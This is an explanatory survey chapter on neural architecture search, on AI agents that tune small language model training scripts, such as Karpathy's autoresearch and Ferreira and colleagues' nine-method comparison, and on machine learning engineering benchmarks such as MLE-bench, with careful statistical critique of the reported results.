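The compute needed for search did fall, but the errors in the last column don't compare the search methods fairly. The networks had different sizes, and from 2017 the researchers also used cutout, a training trick that hides a random square of each image. Cutout alone lowered the ENAS network's error from 3.54% to 2.89%, a larger change than the differences between many of the search methods.

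### Random architectures and better training

A search method should beat random choices from the same space. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and on Penn Treebank, a collection of text for testing language models. Random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both. They also combined random search with weight sharing, using no controller and no gradients for the architecture. They trained one large network on randomly chosen candidates and used its weights to compare a random sample of designs. This did better than the early-stopping version, setting a new record among architecture search methods on Penn Treebank and coming close to the best on CIFAR-10.

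Li and Talwalkar also had trouble reproducing published results, and released their own code and random seeds so that others could check theirs. They describe the field as promising but immature in a blog post about the work, Determined AI's *Random Search is a hard baseline to beat for Neural Architecture Search*. In an earlier post, they had judged that specialized methods were not ready for widespread adoption.

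Random search did so well largely because the search space contained few bad networks. In a 2020 study, Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The designs' accuracy averaged about 97.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The DARTS result in the table corresponds to 97.24%, about one standard deviation above that average. Liu and colleagues ran their search four times and kept the best cell, so the best of four random designs might have come close. This comparison is rough, because the two teams trained their networks separately, and Liu and colleagues' own random baseline did worse, with an error of 3.29% (96.71% accuracy).

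Yang, Esperança and Carlucci compared eight search methods on five datasets and found that many barely beat the average random architecture. How the architectures were trained mattered more than which one was chosen. Training the same architectures with different combinations of training techniques changed accuracy by about three percentage points, many times the spread between random architectures.

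Also in 2020, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues found that weight sharing partly caused the weak results. Candidates that share weights interfere with each other's training, so their ranking inside the large network can differ greatly from their ranking when each trains alone. The same year, Arber Zela and colleagues described another weakness of DARTS. In some search spaces, it fills the cell with operations that just copy their input, which help the mixed network train quickly but make a poor final network.

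Old architectures also improved with new training methods. ResNet-50, designed by hand in 2015, typically scored about 76% on ImageNet. In 2019 Google presented EfficientNet, a family of networks that people had scaled up from a small one found by architecture search. A member of the family that needed about as much computation as ResNet-50 scored about 83%. In 2021 Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou trained an unchanged ResNet-50 with a modern recipe and reached 80.4%. More than half of EfficientNet's apparent advantage had therefore come from something other than its architecture.

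### Where architecture search still helps

Supporters of architecture search could reply that these tests were unreliable because, when each search takes days, researchers can run only a few, and chance decides the comparison. Some researchers therefore trained every network in a small search space once and published the results, so that a search could look up a score instead of training a network. The first such table, NAS-Bench-101, covers about 423,000 architectures on CIFAR-10. Gijsbers and colleagues explain that it was meant to open the field to people without enormous computing resources. With such a table, a researcher can repeat a search hundreds of times in an afternoon. In the tests published with NAS-Bench-101, evolutionary and Bayesian methods reliably beat random search, but only by a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy. Guided search is thus better than random search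 even in a good search space, but the improvement can be too small to see in a handful of runs.

Search has more to offer when the network must also run fast on a particular chip. People have good intuitions about which layers make a network accurate, but fewer about how many milliseconds each layer takes on a given phone. MnasNet, which Google researchers published in 2018, measured the delay on a real phone during the search and used the reward

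accuracy × (delay / target)^−0.07

A network that takes twice the target time has its accuracy multiplied by 0.95, so it must be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to earn the same reward as one that meets the target. The search found a network that was 1.8 times as fast as MobileNetV2, the leading human-designed network for phones, and slightly more accurate on ImageNet. An engineer who needs networks for ten chips can repeat the search ten times, whereas designing ten networks by hand would take far longer.

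Companies still used architecture search in this way in 2025, for language models. Nvidia made several of its Llama-Nemotron models by searching for faster versions of Meta's Llama models. Its method, Puzzle, trains replacements for each layer that need less computation, such as a narrower layer or one without attention, and measures how each affects quality and speed. A program then picks the combination that loses the least quality within a limit on time and memory, and Nvidia trains the resulting model further to recover lost quality. In the first published example, a model with 51 billion weights kept 98.4% of the accuracy of the 70-billion original and produced text 2.17 times as fast. Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, chose the layout of its LFM2 models with a search that measured speed and memory on the target devices. The resulting layout uses mostly short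 convolutions, which combine each token with its close neighbors, and a few attention layers.

For the largest models, developers seem to rely more on scaling up than on elaborate search. Jamieson and Talwalkar relay one account of the practice in 2026, in which a company trains several small models, makes the best ones bigger and trains them on more data, then repeats the process with the best of those. This resembles successive halving, except that the models grow each round. Jamieson does not claim that Hyperband inspired it. Engineers can also ask agents to edit an architecture directly, so they don't have to list the options in advance.

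In most of these successes, people had done much of the design before the search began. They chose operations that already worked, arranged the cells in a pattern that trains reliably, and supplied the training recipe. The search then found a good architecture in a space where most architectures were already good. AutoGluon's preset models and the fixed settings of Schedule-Free AdamW benefited from similar preparation.

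A wider search space leaves more room to find something new, but it also contains far more designs that do not work. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google explored a wide space with Primer, a search that could rearrange the basic mathematical operations inside a language model. They started from a working transformer, the standard design for language models, because almost any random program in that space would be useless. Most of the benefit came from two simple changes, one of which was to square the output of a common function inside each layer. Nvidia later used that change in its language models.

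## Agents that tune a small language model

The search algorithms described so far choose from settings and designs that a person has listed in advance. An agent can instead rewrite the training script itself. Small language models are convenient for comparing the two approaches because a trial takes only minutes and some of the improvements carry over to larger models.

### One file, five minutes, one score

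In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees and later head of AI at Tesla, released a program that gives this job to an agent. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes three files. One prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the network, the training algorithm and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of instructions in plain English, which a person writes. The agent then repeats a loop:

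1. It edits the training script.
2. It trains the model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. It reads the score, keeps the edit if the score improved, and otherwise discards it.

This allows about 12 trials an hour, or 100 in a night. The score is validation bits per byte:

bits per byte = total loss on the validation text, in bits / length of that text in bytes

The score is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better. Loss per token would be a worse measure, because shorter tokens are easier to predict and a model could score better just by splitting text into smaller pieces. The fixed training time also keeps the comparison fair, since a larger network has to make up for completing fewer training steps. The drawback, which Karpathy acknowledges, is that people with different hardware cannot compare their scores, because a faster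 GPU gets through more text in five minutes.

*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the result that made the project famous. In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, its training time fell by 11%. Karpathy had already tuned the script by hand, but the agent still found oversights, such as poorly chosen AdamW settings and an untuned weight decay schedule.

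The larger model was part of *nanochat*, Karpathy's project for training small chat models at low cost. Its leaderboard records how long a machine with eight GPUs takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a standard set of tests. People had cut this time from 3.04 hours in late January to 2.02 hours in early March, and the agent's changes brought it to about 1.8. The largest earlier cut, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came from changing the training dataset. The agent in autoresearch cannot change the dataset, because the data preparation is in the file it may not edit.

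### The objection that this is hyperparameter tuning

Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had rediscovered AutoML. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one commenter wrote that most of the trend "boils down to reinventing hyper-parameter tuning". Karpathy called this short-sighted, because the agent learns from earlier trials, uses tools and can change the code in any way. But he conceded that without more specific instructions the agent does something resembling hyperparameter tuning, and he had briefly considered the name "autotune". Kahn quotes him as calling older forms of architecture search "totally useless by comparison".

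The logs of such runs partly support the critics. *AutoScientists* (2026) gave the same task to a team of agents, which lowered the score from 0.9948 to 0.9777. Halving the batch size accounted for more than half of the improvement. The team also kept changes that reduced the number of layers from eight to seven, shortened the attention window in some layers, and cut the iterations in one step of the Muon algorithm from five to four. A person could have listed all of these numbers for a search algorithm.

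In a second round of autoresearch, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible. The agent again did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote code for new parts of the network. Two of these helped, and the time to beat GPT-2 fell from 1.8 to 1.65 hours. Tuning numeric settings alone could not have produced these two additions, although Karpathy had pointed the agent to other people's work for ideas.

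Another commenter replied that Bayesian optimization would have found the vast majority of the agent's changes much faster if someone had set up the right search space. Another doubt was that five-minute runs might favor changes that help only early in training, a problem similar to the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues found. The batch size is a likely example. The *AutoScientists* team halved it to about 262,000 tokens, while one human record on the nanochat leaderboard came from raising it to a million. Both choices can be right because the best batch size grows with the amount of training data, but an engineer who used the smaller value in the longer run would probably lose time. Karpathy's 11% is stronger evidence than any five-minute score because the larger model trained for much longer.

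The loop also keeps a change after a single run, so some of the gains it keeps are luck. Karpathy's agent posted a report on GitHub about an overnight session in which it lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. A commenter there quotes Karpathy as saying that one earlier gain had not reproduced, that "seed 137" had not helped either, and that "these things are fragile". Jordan's experiment suggests that an agent that tries different random seeds is mostly selecting on noise. Another commenter asked whether so many experiments would eventually spoil the validation set, since every change is judged on the same text.

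### Nine methods on the same task

Ferreira and colleagues directly tested the claim about Bayesian optimization. They ran nine methods on Karpathy's training task, each for 24 hours of training time and with three seeds. TPE, CMA-ES, SMAC and random search were the four classical methods. Four others relied on a language model. In two versions of a method called LLAMBO, the language model predicts how well candidate settings will score. In another, the model chose values directly, and in the last it could rewrite the training script. The ninth, Centaur, was a hybrid that the team designed.

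All the methods except the one that rewrote the script searched the same 14 settings, including the depth, the batch size, four learning rates and the pattern of attention windows. The team mainly used Qwen3.5, an open model, in versions with 0.8 and 27 billion weights. For code editing and Centaur, they also tried stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every search started from Karpathy's default script, which scored about 0.991 on their hardware. The table gives each method's best score, as a mean and standard deviation over the three seeds, and the share of trials that crashed because they ran out of memory.

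| Method | Best score | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur with Qwen 0.8B | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 | 13% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6 editing code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen 27B editing code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
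| Gemini 3.1 Pro editing code | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, original version, with Qwen 27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen 27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Qwen barely improved on the default script when it had to choose values for the 14 settings. It changed too little from one trial to the next. With every numeric setting scaled to run from 0 to 1, its successive trials were 0.06 apart on average, compared with 0.41 for TPE. The version with 0.8 billion weights did about as well, at 0.9908. But the team did not give this job to Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result applies to weaker models.

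Among the better methods, many of the gaps are small compared with the spread between seeds. With three runs each and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between two means is

√((s₁² + s₂²) / 3)

With so few runs, a difference has to be roughly three times its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error |
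|---|---|---|
| TPE better than random search | 0.0105 | 0.0016 |
| TPE better than Gemini 3.1 Pro editing code | 0.0058 | 0.0011 |
| TPE better than Opus 4.6 editing code | 0.0002 | 0.0019 |
| Opus 4.6 editing code better than CMA-ES | 0.0015 | 0.0026 |
| Centaur with Qwen 0.8B better than TPE | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 better than TPE | 0.0029 | 0.0013 |

TPE clearly beat random search and Gemini. Opus 4.6 tied with TPE, since they differed by only 0.0002, though Ferreira and colleagues also write that Opus 4.6 falls short. Centaur with a model of only 0.8 billion weights likewise tied with the best classical method, though they claim it outperforms all of them. Even Centaur's best result, with Opus 4.6, is probably but not certainly better than TPE's. The luckiest of the three CMA-ES runs reached 0.9741, almost the same as that result, while the unluckiest ended at 0.9829.

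### Crashes and costs

Ferreira and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that avoiding memory crashes matters more than trying diverse settings. SMAC crashed more than twice as often as CMA-ES and did at least as well, while the method with the fewest crashes finished last. A trial that runs out of memory also stops within 30 seconds, so crashes take little time. Random search still completed about 250 full runs per seed, compared with about 280 for TPE.

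A low crash rate is more useful as a sign that a search has learned which settings fit in memory. TPE and CMA-ES learned this from the scores. The original version of LLAMBO did not, although its language model was shown every failed trial. Stronger models made fewer such mistakes when editing code. The crash rate was 19% for the smallest Qwen model, 12% for the larger one, and 5% or less for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

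The 24 hours include only training time, not the time the language model takes to respond, and the comparison also leaves out the cost of using the model. A code-editing model writes a complete new script for every trial, whereas TPE needs very little computation. Even without counting this difference, the classical methods needed only about a quarter of the training time to match Qwen 27B editing code. If the comparison had included the cost of the language model, TPE would have beaten Opus 4.6 instead of tying with it. But the comparison also leaves out the work of a person who knows enough to set sensible ranges for 14 settings. The code-editing agent did not need those ranges.

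The test may also understate what agents can do. For each trial, the language model received one prompt containing the best script so far and the results of earlier trials, and answered with a new script. It could not look anything up or run a quick check, and the team had switched off Qwen's option to reason before answering, whereas Karpathy's instructions are for a full coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex.

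### Centaur, a hybrid of the two

Ferreira and colleagues built Centaur because the two kinds of method fail in different ways. CMA-ES keeps an accurate record of where good scores lie but does not know what any setting means. A language model knows a lot about training networks but loses track of results over hundreds of trials. Each trial in Centaur goes through these steps:

1. CMA-ES draws a candidate from its cloud of promising settings.
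2. On a random 30% of trials, the program shows the language model this candidate, together with the center, width and shape of the cloud, the five best trials and the last 20.
3. The language model may replace the candidate with its own, and nearly always does.
4. The program trains the network with the chosen settings.
5. CMA-ES updates its cloud with the result, whichever of the two chose the settings.

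One trial shows what the language model adds. CMA-ES had proposed long attention windows in every layer and batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model switched to short windows, which use less memory, and rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, because GPUs work more efficiently with powers of two. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3, closer to where good results had clustered. The trial scored better than any earlier trial in that run.

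It is less clear how much such interventions contribute overall. In the same run, the language model chose the settings in 88 of 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements, or about one in 15 trials, compared with one in 10 for CMA-ES. The language model may also help indirectly, since its trials move the cloud of settings that CMA-ES samples from. Centaur with Qwen 27B varied much less between seeds than CMA-ES alone, which fits this explanation, but three seeds are too few to measure that variation well.

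The team also varied the share of trials that the language model controls, using two seeds for each share except 30%, which had three.

| Trials chosen by the language model | Qwen 0.8B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

At 80%, both versions did much worse, so the language model is better as an occasional adviser than as the main searcher. Between 10% and 50%, the larger model's scores rise and fall without a pattern, which suggests that differences of one or two thousandths are mostly chance. Qwen 0.8B at 10% came within 0.0005 of Centaur with Opus 4.6, which the team ran only at 30%, so the stronger model may matter less than the main results imply.

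### Later results on the same and similar tasks

No team seems to have repeated the nine-method comparison with newer models, but later work addresses parts of it. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) tested 12 language models at choosing settings one trial after another. On a task of training a language model on web text, all 12 scored between 75.6 and 80.1 on the benchmark's scale, with Claude in the middle at 77.7. The choice of model mattered much more on other tasks, with scores ranging from 45 to 258 on a small regression problem about yachts. The similar results of the two Qwen models on the 14 settings may therefore reflect the task of tuning a language model as much as they reflect the abilities of language models in general.

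*Large Discovery Models* (2026) presents evidence that 14 settings are a small part of what can be improved. Its program combines a language model that edits the training script with a statistical model that learns from past trials and guides the search. From a starting score of 1.0069, Karpathy's original loop leveled off near 0.977 after about 255 runs, while the combined program reached 0.934. The combined program's improvement of 0.073 is more than four times what Centaur with Opus 4.6 gained over the default in Ferreira's test. These figures come from one example run of each program, so they are much weaker evidence than an average over seeds, but the gap between the two programs' scores is more than ten times the spread that Ferreira and colleagues found for most of their methods.

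The program's developers also report 0.902 after 59 runs on a newer GPU, which mainly shows how much the hardware matters. Scores before any search ranged from 0.991 to 1.007 across these studies. That difference is about as large as the whole improvement in Ferreira's test, so ranking all the published scores together would be meaningless.

*Large Discovery Models*, Centaur and *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) all pair a language model with a statistical method that keeps track of results. An agent that can write code could also call a tuning program itself, as a commenter on Hacker News suggested to Karpathy. The agent could then concentrate on changes that are not on any predefined list.

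### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam videos

A much larger campaign seems at first to show agents doing this. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) let two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 10,469 experiments over 27 days on recognizing collisions in 1,500 dashcam videos. Each design passed the video through a backbone, a large pretrained network whose weights stayed fixed. A smaller network, the encoder, then learned to interpret the backbone's output over the course of the video. The agents chose the backbone, the encoder, the loss function and the training settings by filling in a configuration file. The campaign used 3,227 GPU-hours and cost about $2,000 in language model calls.

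Li reports that architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and concludes that the agents did genuine architecture search. The figure comes from sorting the experiments into 12 groups, one for each combination of backbone and encoder, and computing

share explained = variation between the group averages / total variation

This share depends on which options the agents tried and how often. Suppose half of the experiments use a backbone with an average score of 0.90, half use one with an average of 0.56, and scores within each half have a standard deviation of 0.04. The choice of backbone then explains 95% of the variation. If the agents use only the better backbone, that choice explains none of the variation, even though the backbone performs the same as before. Similarly, if the agents had tried a few absurd learning rates, the training settings would have looked far more important.

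Li's additional checks show that the share depends heavily on the mix of experiments. It fell from 94% to 50% when ten experiments were drawn from each group. Among experiments that used the best backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the backbone, which includes not only a layout but also weights that its developers trained on a huge amount of data. V-JEPA 2 learned from video, while its rivals learned from still images. Choosing it for a video task was a good decision that saved a lot of effort, but the agents selected an existing network rather than designing one.

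It is also unclear how much credit the agents deserve for choosing V-JEPA 2. They spent the first ten days on backbones trained on still images. If V-JEPA 2 was already one of the six options, random search would have had an 84% chance of trying it within ten experiments. The agents deserve more credit if they added it themselves. Automatic sweeps over numeric settings made up 7.6% of the experiments but 13% of the hundred best, so ordinary tuning was more productive than average.

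Li repeated the analysis on a second set of collision videos, where architecture explained 75% of the variation and a different backbone performed best. Those 31 experiments used random configurations, so they are not evidence of what agents can discover. The small sample also inflates the share explained by architecture. If the 31 scores were pure noise, dividing them into 12 groups would still explain 37% of the variation on average.

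### Bugs and unexplained scores

Much of the campaign's progress came from repairing the program around the agents. Within three days in late February, Li fixed four faults:

- The evaluation used the wrong split of the data, so test results were contaminated.
- The program ignored the choice of loss function.
- The program ignored the choice of how to combine the video frames.
- The evaluation prepared the videos differently from the training.

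The best score rose from 0.848 before the fixes to 0.9245 after them, and Li attributes most of the improvement over the full campaign to these fixes. The agents had not noticed that some of their choices had no effect. For most of the campaign, an agent that compared two loss functions was using the same one in both runs. Li explains that the agents wrote configurations but could not check what the code did with them. Ignored settings gave no error message and still produced plausible scores. The agents were good at repairing crashes, which do produce error messages, and 52 of 64 automatic fixes succeeded at the first attempt.

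The records are also incomplete. Only 1,337 of the 10,469 experiments had configurations that Li could fully use in the analysis, and the 94% is based on 838 of them. Some of the reported counts conflict. Li writes that the wrong data split affected 8,730 experiments and that 3,003 ran after the last fix, but these add up to more than 10,469. The analysis within V-JEPA 2 covers 2,039 experiments, more than the 1,337 with fully usable configurations.

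A more serious conflict is between the scores Li reports. Li measures average precision. A program ranks the videos by the model's predicted probability of a collision, computes at each real collision the share of videos up to that point that are real collisions, and averages these shares. If three collisions rank first, second and fourth, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. Li gives 0.9245 as the best result of the campaign. But in the comparison with random search, Li reports 0.985 for the agents after 50 experiments and 0.965 for random search. If all these scores measured the same thing, random search would have beaten the agents' best design. The two sets of scores must come from different data or different scoring, and Li does not explain the difference.

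Even if the comparison is internally consistent, it favors the agents. Their 50 experiments are the first ones after the last bug fix. By then the agents could draw on thousands of earlier results and had settled on V-JEPA 2, while random search started with no information. The campaign therefore does not show how much better the agents are at searching than random search.

### What case reports leave out

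METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI agents, explains why such reports are hard to interpret. It examined the public contest from which Karpathy's agent borrowed ideas. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four records credit an AI agent together with a person. METR judged these four contributions to be shallow or moderate in depth, based on existing ideas, and similar to recent human ones.

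The public record contains only successes, and it doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing the agents used, or how closely people directed them. The models may also have seen the relevant ideas in training. Karpathy's case is better documented than most. The number of trials is known, and the changes also worked on a larger model, so it is good evidence that an agent can improve a script an expert had already tuned. But Karpathy did not run TPE for the same two days, so the 11% gain doesn't show that the job needed an agent.

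One of the four records also qualifies the lesson from Li's bugs, because it shows that an agent can sometimes catch this kind of fault. An agent called Station discovered that the contest's compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months.

Ferreira's controlled test makes the missing comparison and counts failures against each method. But it covers only one task, and every model that edited code used the same simple harness. Other work suggests that the harness alone can change the result. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) changed one part of an agent's memory at a time and kept everything else the same. It tested three models on ten machine learning competitions, with 100 attempts at each, and on 50 problems that involved speeding up GPU code, with 50 attempts at each.

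In the basic version, the agent forgot its oldest attempts when its memory was full. The best alternative, called folding, kept a short summary of every attempt and let the agent reopen any attempt in full. Folding improved results for every model on both sets of tasks, by 1.6% to 7.9% in the competitions and by 8.3% to 19.2% on GPU code. Merging older attempts into one running summary improved results by only 0.3% on average.

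*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) found only minor differences between harnesses when the model stayed the same, and concluded that the model matters more. Tam and colleagues' results also show a larger effect from the model. In the competitions, where 100 stands for a gold medal, the weakest model scored 70.5 with the basic memory and 76.1 with folding, while the strongest scored 93.2 with the basic memory. The better harness therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two models.

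Gains of this size could still matter in Ferreira's comparison, because Opus 4.6 and TPE were tied and the main weakness the team saw in language models was losing track of earlier trials. Tam and colleagues did not run their agent on Karpathy's task, so it is unknown whether a better memory would put a code-editing agent ahead of TPE there.

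## Benchmarks of whole machine learning engineering tasks

Karpathy's agent began with a working training script, but engineers often begin with only a dataset and a goal. Several benchmarks now test agents on this larger job. In 2024, agents won medals in about a sixth of the past Kaggle competitions in the best known of these benchmarks, and by August 2026 they won medals in about 70%. Published solutions to the competitions may account for part of that rise. Agents still trail people at turning a raw language model into a useful one.

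### Seventy-five past competitions

OpenAI released *MLE-bench* in 2024. It consists of 75 finished Kaggle competitions, with tasks such as spotting toxic comments or predicting volcanic eruptions. The agent receives the description and the data, usually has 24 hours, and must produce a file of predictions for test rows whose answers it cannot see. A program grades the file and works out where it would have ranked among the human teams. The medals follow Kaggle's own rules:

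| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |

In a competition with 1,315 teams, 12th place earns gold and 131st place earns bronze. The main result reported is usually the share of competitions in which an agent wins any medal.

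OpenAI also rated the competitions by difficulty, with 22 low, 38 medium and 15 high. *When Agents Train Algorithms* explains that a low rating means an experienced person could write a solution in under two hours, not counting the time to train the model.

The best setup in 2024 combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with a harness called AIDE and won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, list a nearly identical figure for it alongside later systems, including their own:

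| Harness and language model | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 24 | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 68.2% | 34.2% | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| Leeroo, Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 68.2% | 44.7% | 40.0% | 50.7% |
| MARS+, Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 78.8% | 60.5% | 44.4% | 62.7% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 46.7% | 65.3% |

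In August 2026 a team at Huawei reported that *ScienceFlow* (2026) scored 70.2% in 24 hours, which appears to be the highest score so far on the full set. Its five-point lead over MLEvolve is probably not luck, since repeated runs of each system varied by only about a point, but ScienceFlow had twice as much time.

Most of the systems in the table differ in both harness and language model, so it is hard to tell which caused the improvement. Leeroo and MARS+ used the same model for the same time and scored 12 points apart, so the harness can matter a good deal, though hardware also varies across the systems.

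### How the agents search

AIDE treats a machine learning engineering task as a search through complete programs. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as a tree of programs, which AIDE extends by drafting a program from scratch, debugging a broken one, or improving a working one with a single change.

One competition serves as an example in Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*. It is not one of the 75, but it has the same form. The agent must predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule, such as a ban on advertising. It gets 2,029 labeled comments, each with the text of the rule and a few sample comments that break it or comply with it. The test data include rules that never appear in the training data. The score is the chance that a comment that breaks a rule gets a higher predicted probability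 than one that does not, averaged over the rules. AIDE might proceed like this:

1. It drafts a program that turns each comment into a list of numbers with a pretrained text model, then fits a logistic regression to those numbers.
2. It runs the program, which crashes on a misspelled column name. A language model reads the output and marks the program as broken.
3. It debugs the program, which now runs and prints a validation score.
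4. It improves the program by adding one new input, the similarity between each comment and the sample comments. If the validation score is the best so far, the next improvement starts from this version.
5. When time runs out, it submits the predictions of the program with the best validation score.

Jin and colleagues print a solution, written by another agent, that uses these similarities and also counts the web links in each comment. Most importantly, it validates by holding out all the comments for one rule at a time, to imitate the unseen rules in the test. A random split would put comments about the same rule on both sides and probably give a higher validation score. Optimizing that score alone therefore wouldn't correct the choice of a random split, so the agent has to understand the task to choose the right one.

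AIDE can also waste most of its time on programs that fail. Ko and colleagues ran it with a small open model of 9 billion weights on 17 of the easier competitions. In the first eight hours of each attempt, it ran about 145 programs, and 84% of them crashed. Crashes are usually quick, but the 3% of programs that ran past their time limit took half of the total running time. To avoid some of this waste, the team trained a model on about 500,000 logged runs to predict, without running a program, what it would print. The agent could then write four candidates at each step and run only the most promising. Over 12 hours, the best version of this method raised the average position on the human leaderboards from the 45th percentile to the 52nd. The prediction model was trained on other programs for the same 17 competitions, so it would probably help less on a new competition.

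MLE-STAR, an agent that Google researchers published in 2025, starts by searching the web for models that suit the task, so it does not rely only on the language model's training. It then builds a first program and runs ablations, removing or changing one part at a time to see how much the validation score changes. If simplifying the text cleaning lowers the score by 0.002 and swapping the text model lowers it by 0.05, the agent tries several new versions of the text model before it runs the ablations again.

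MLEvolve divides its time among several branches of programs. A program earns −1 if it fails, 1 if it runs without improving on the best score in its branch, and 2 if it sets a new best. Early in the search, the harness mostly picks the branch with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(ln(N + 1) / n)

where n is the number of times it has visited that branch, N is the number of visits to all of them, and c sets how strongly it favors branches it has rarely tried. For example, after 20 visits, branch A has had 15 with an average reward of 1.2, and branch B has had 5 with an average of 0.8. If c is 1.4, B wins by 1.89 to 1.83. If c is 0.5, A wins by 1.43 to 1.19. MLEvolve lowers c as time passes, and increasingly skips the formula to work directly on the best programs found anywhere. When a branch stops improving, the agent looks at strong programs from other branches for ideas.

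Du and colleagues tested these parts on the 22 easiest competitions. The full system won 18 medals. It won 15 when they replaced its search method with a standard tree search, and 15 when they removed its memory of earlier attempts. A difference of three medals across 22 competitions is small, but both results were in the direction they expected.

ScienceFlow saves the whole working directory, including trained models, at each result, so the agent can return to an earlier state and try a different approach.

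### What a medal measures

The medal count depends heavily on a few thresholds. Ko and colleagues examined 306 final submissions from six versions of their agent on the 17 competitions. The submissions won 31 gold medals, but 17 of those came from one competition with only 50 human teams, where fifth place earns gold. Twelve competitions produced no golds. In a contest to recognize cactuses in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score, so a submission that scores 0.99996 out of 1 wins no medal.

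The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. AIDE alone won gold in 6 of 51 attempts, and one version with the prediction model won 3. Yet that version submitted valid predictions more often and had a higher average percentile, 47 against 37. Ko and colleagues therefore prefer percentiles, though these can also change sharply with a small difference in score. In a competition on rewriting text as it would sound when read aloud, an accuracy of 96.4% is at the 6th percentile and 99.0% is at the 47th. The leading systems use much stronger language models and win medals in most competitions, so a few competitions probably distort their totals less.

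Comparison with the human teams is also only approximate. OpenAI had to split Kaggle's original training data again for most competitions, so the agents train on fewer rows than people did and face different test rows. But they also have newer tools. The contest with 50 teams, on detecting insults in online comments, dates from 2012. *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) reports that its agent's notes from that competition recommend DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, for such tasks. No team could have used that model in 2012, so a medal there is weak evidence that an agent engineers better than people did.

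### Memory and published solutions

Language models' training data may include material about these competitions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* reports that OpenAI used a plagiarism detector to compare submissions with top Kaggle solutions and ran experiments on the effect of memorization. Those checks covered 2024 models, and later models may have memorized more.

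Agents can also find existing solutions while they work. Jin and colleagues point out that a web search, such as MLE-STAR's, can turn up winners' accounts of the competition the agent is trying to solve. Some harnesses come with a library of advice drawn from competition websites, and their developers usually do not report whether they left out the benchmark's competitions. MLEvolve has such a library, though it lists suitable models for each type of task rather than solutions to particular contests. Excluding a competition by name may not be enough, because entrants in a later contest in the same series can reuse the earlier winner's code. After participants raised such concerns, the MLE-bench leaderboard stopped taking new submissions.

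Learning from other competitions is legitimate, since human engineers do it too. To measure how much this helps while avoiding leaks, Jin and colleagues collected 160 competitions and set aside 12 as tests. They drew advice only from winning solutions to the other 148, none of which could have built on the 12. The advice more than doubled an agent's average normalized score and significantly improved 11 of the 12 results. When the agent forecast energy use, every run with advice beat the best run without it, although none of the related competitions was about energy.

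After each competition, HASTE, the agent that Kim and colleagues built, uses a language model to write down what worked and what failed. Another step classifies each lesson as specific to that contest, applicable to similar data or general. On the 22 easiest competitions, HASTE won medals in 9 (40.9%) when it started without any lessons and in 17 (77.3%) after it had accumulated them.

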